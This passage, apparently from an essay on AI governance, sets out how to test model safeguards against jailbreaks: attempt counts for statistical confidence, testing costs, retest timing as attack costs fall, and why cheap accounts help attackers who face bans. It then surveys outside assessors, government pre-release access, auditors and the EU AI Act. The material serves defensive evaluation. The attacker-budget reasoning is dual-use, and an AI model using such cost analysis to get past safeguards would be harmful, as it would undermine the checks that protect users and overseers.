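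To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than 1.7 times in a million attempts, a tester has to make about 1.75 million attempts without success. At 10 cents each, that costs about $175,000, which a leading developer can easily afford. The result would apply only to the method of attack used, so human experts should also look for jailbreaks that automated testing would miss.

The date for retesting can follow from the safety margin. If the chance of success is small and the cost of an attack halves every *h* months, that chance doubles in the same time. A safeguard with a measured chance *s* and a limit *t* then reaches its limit after

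h × log₂(t / s) months

For example, if *s* is 0.25%, *t* is 1% and costs halve every six months, the developer has a year.

Cheaper accounts can help an attacker far more than cheaper tokens. In the calculation with $100 accounts, an attacker spends only about $2 on attempts before each ban, so halving the price of tokens lets the attacker afford about 1% more accounts, while halving the price of an account lets them afford almost twice as many. A developer with effective bans should therefore watch the black market for accounts more closely than its own token prices. New attack software can also change the result suddenly, so the developer should retest when it appears rather than wait for the next scheduled test.

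### Outside checks

Companies have a commercial interest in passing their own tests, but outsiders are starting to get more access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, brings in four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, to evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. These assessors would be well placed to check a budget-based test because they could see how many accounts the testers lost and how the company chose its requests.

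The US government could also run such tests. According to Lawfare, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A test of 1.75 million attempts would fit into 30 days at about 58,000 attempts a day. Expert red-teaming is harder to fit into that period, especially if the developer changes its safeguards halfway through.

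The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 adds outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire them by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards included attacker budgets, auditors could compare companies on the same terms.

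The EU's AI Act makes some of these duties law. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing and to assess and reduce those risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to the models these rules cover. The act does not specify an attacker budget for these tests, so regulators would have to ask for one when they review a company's testing.
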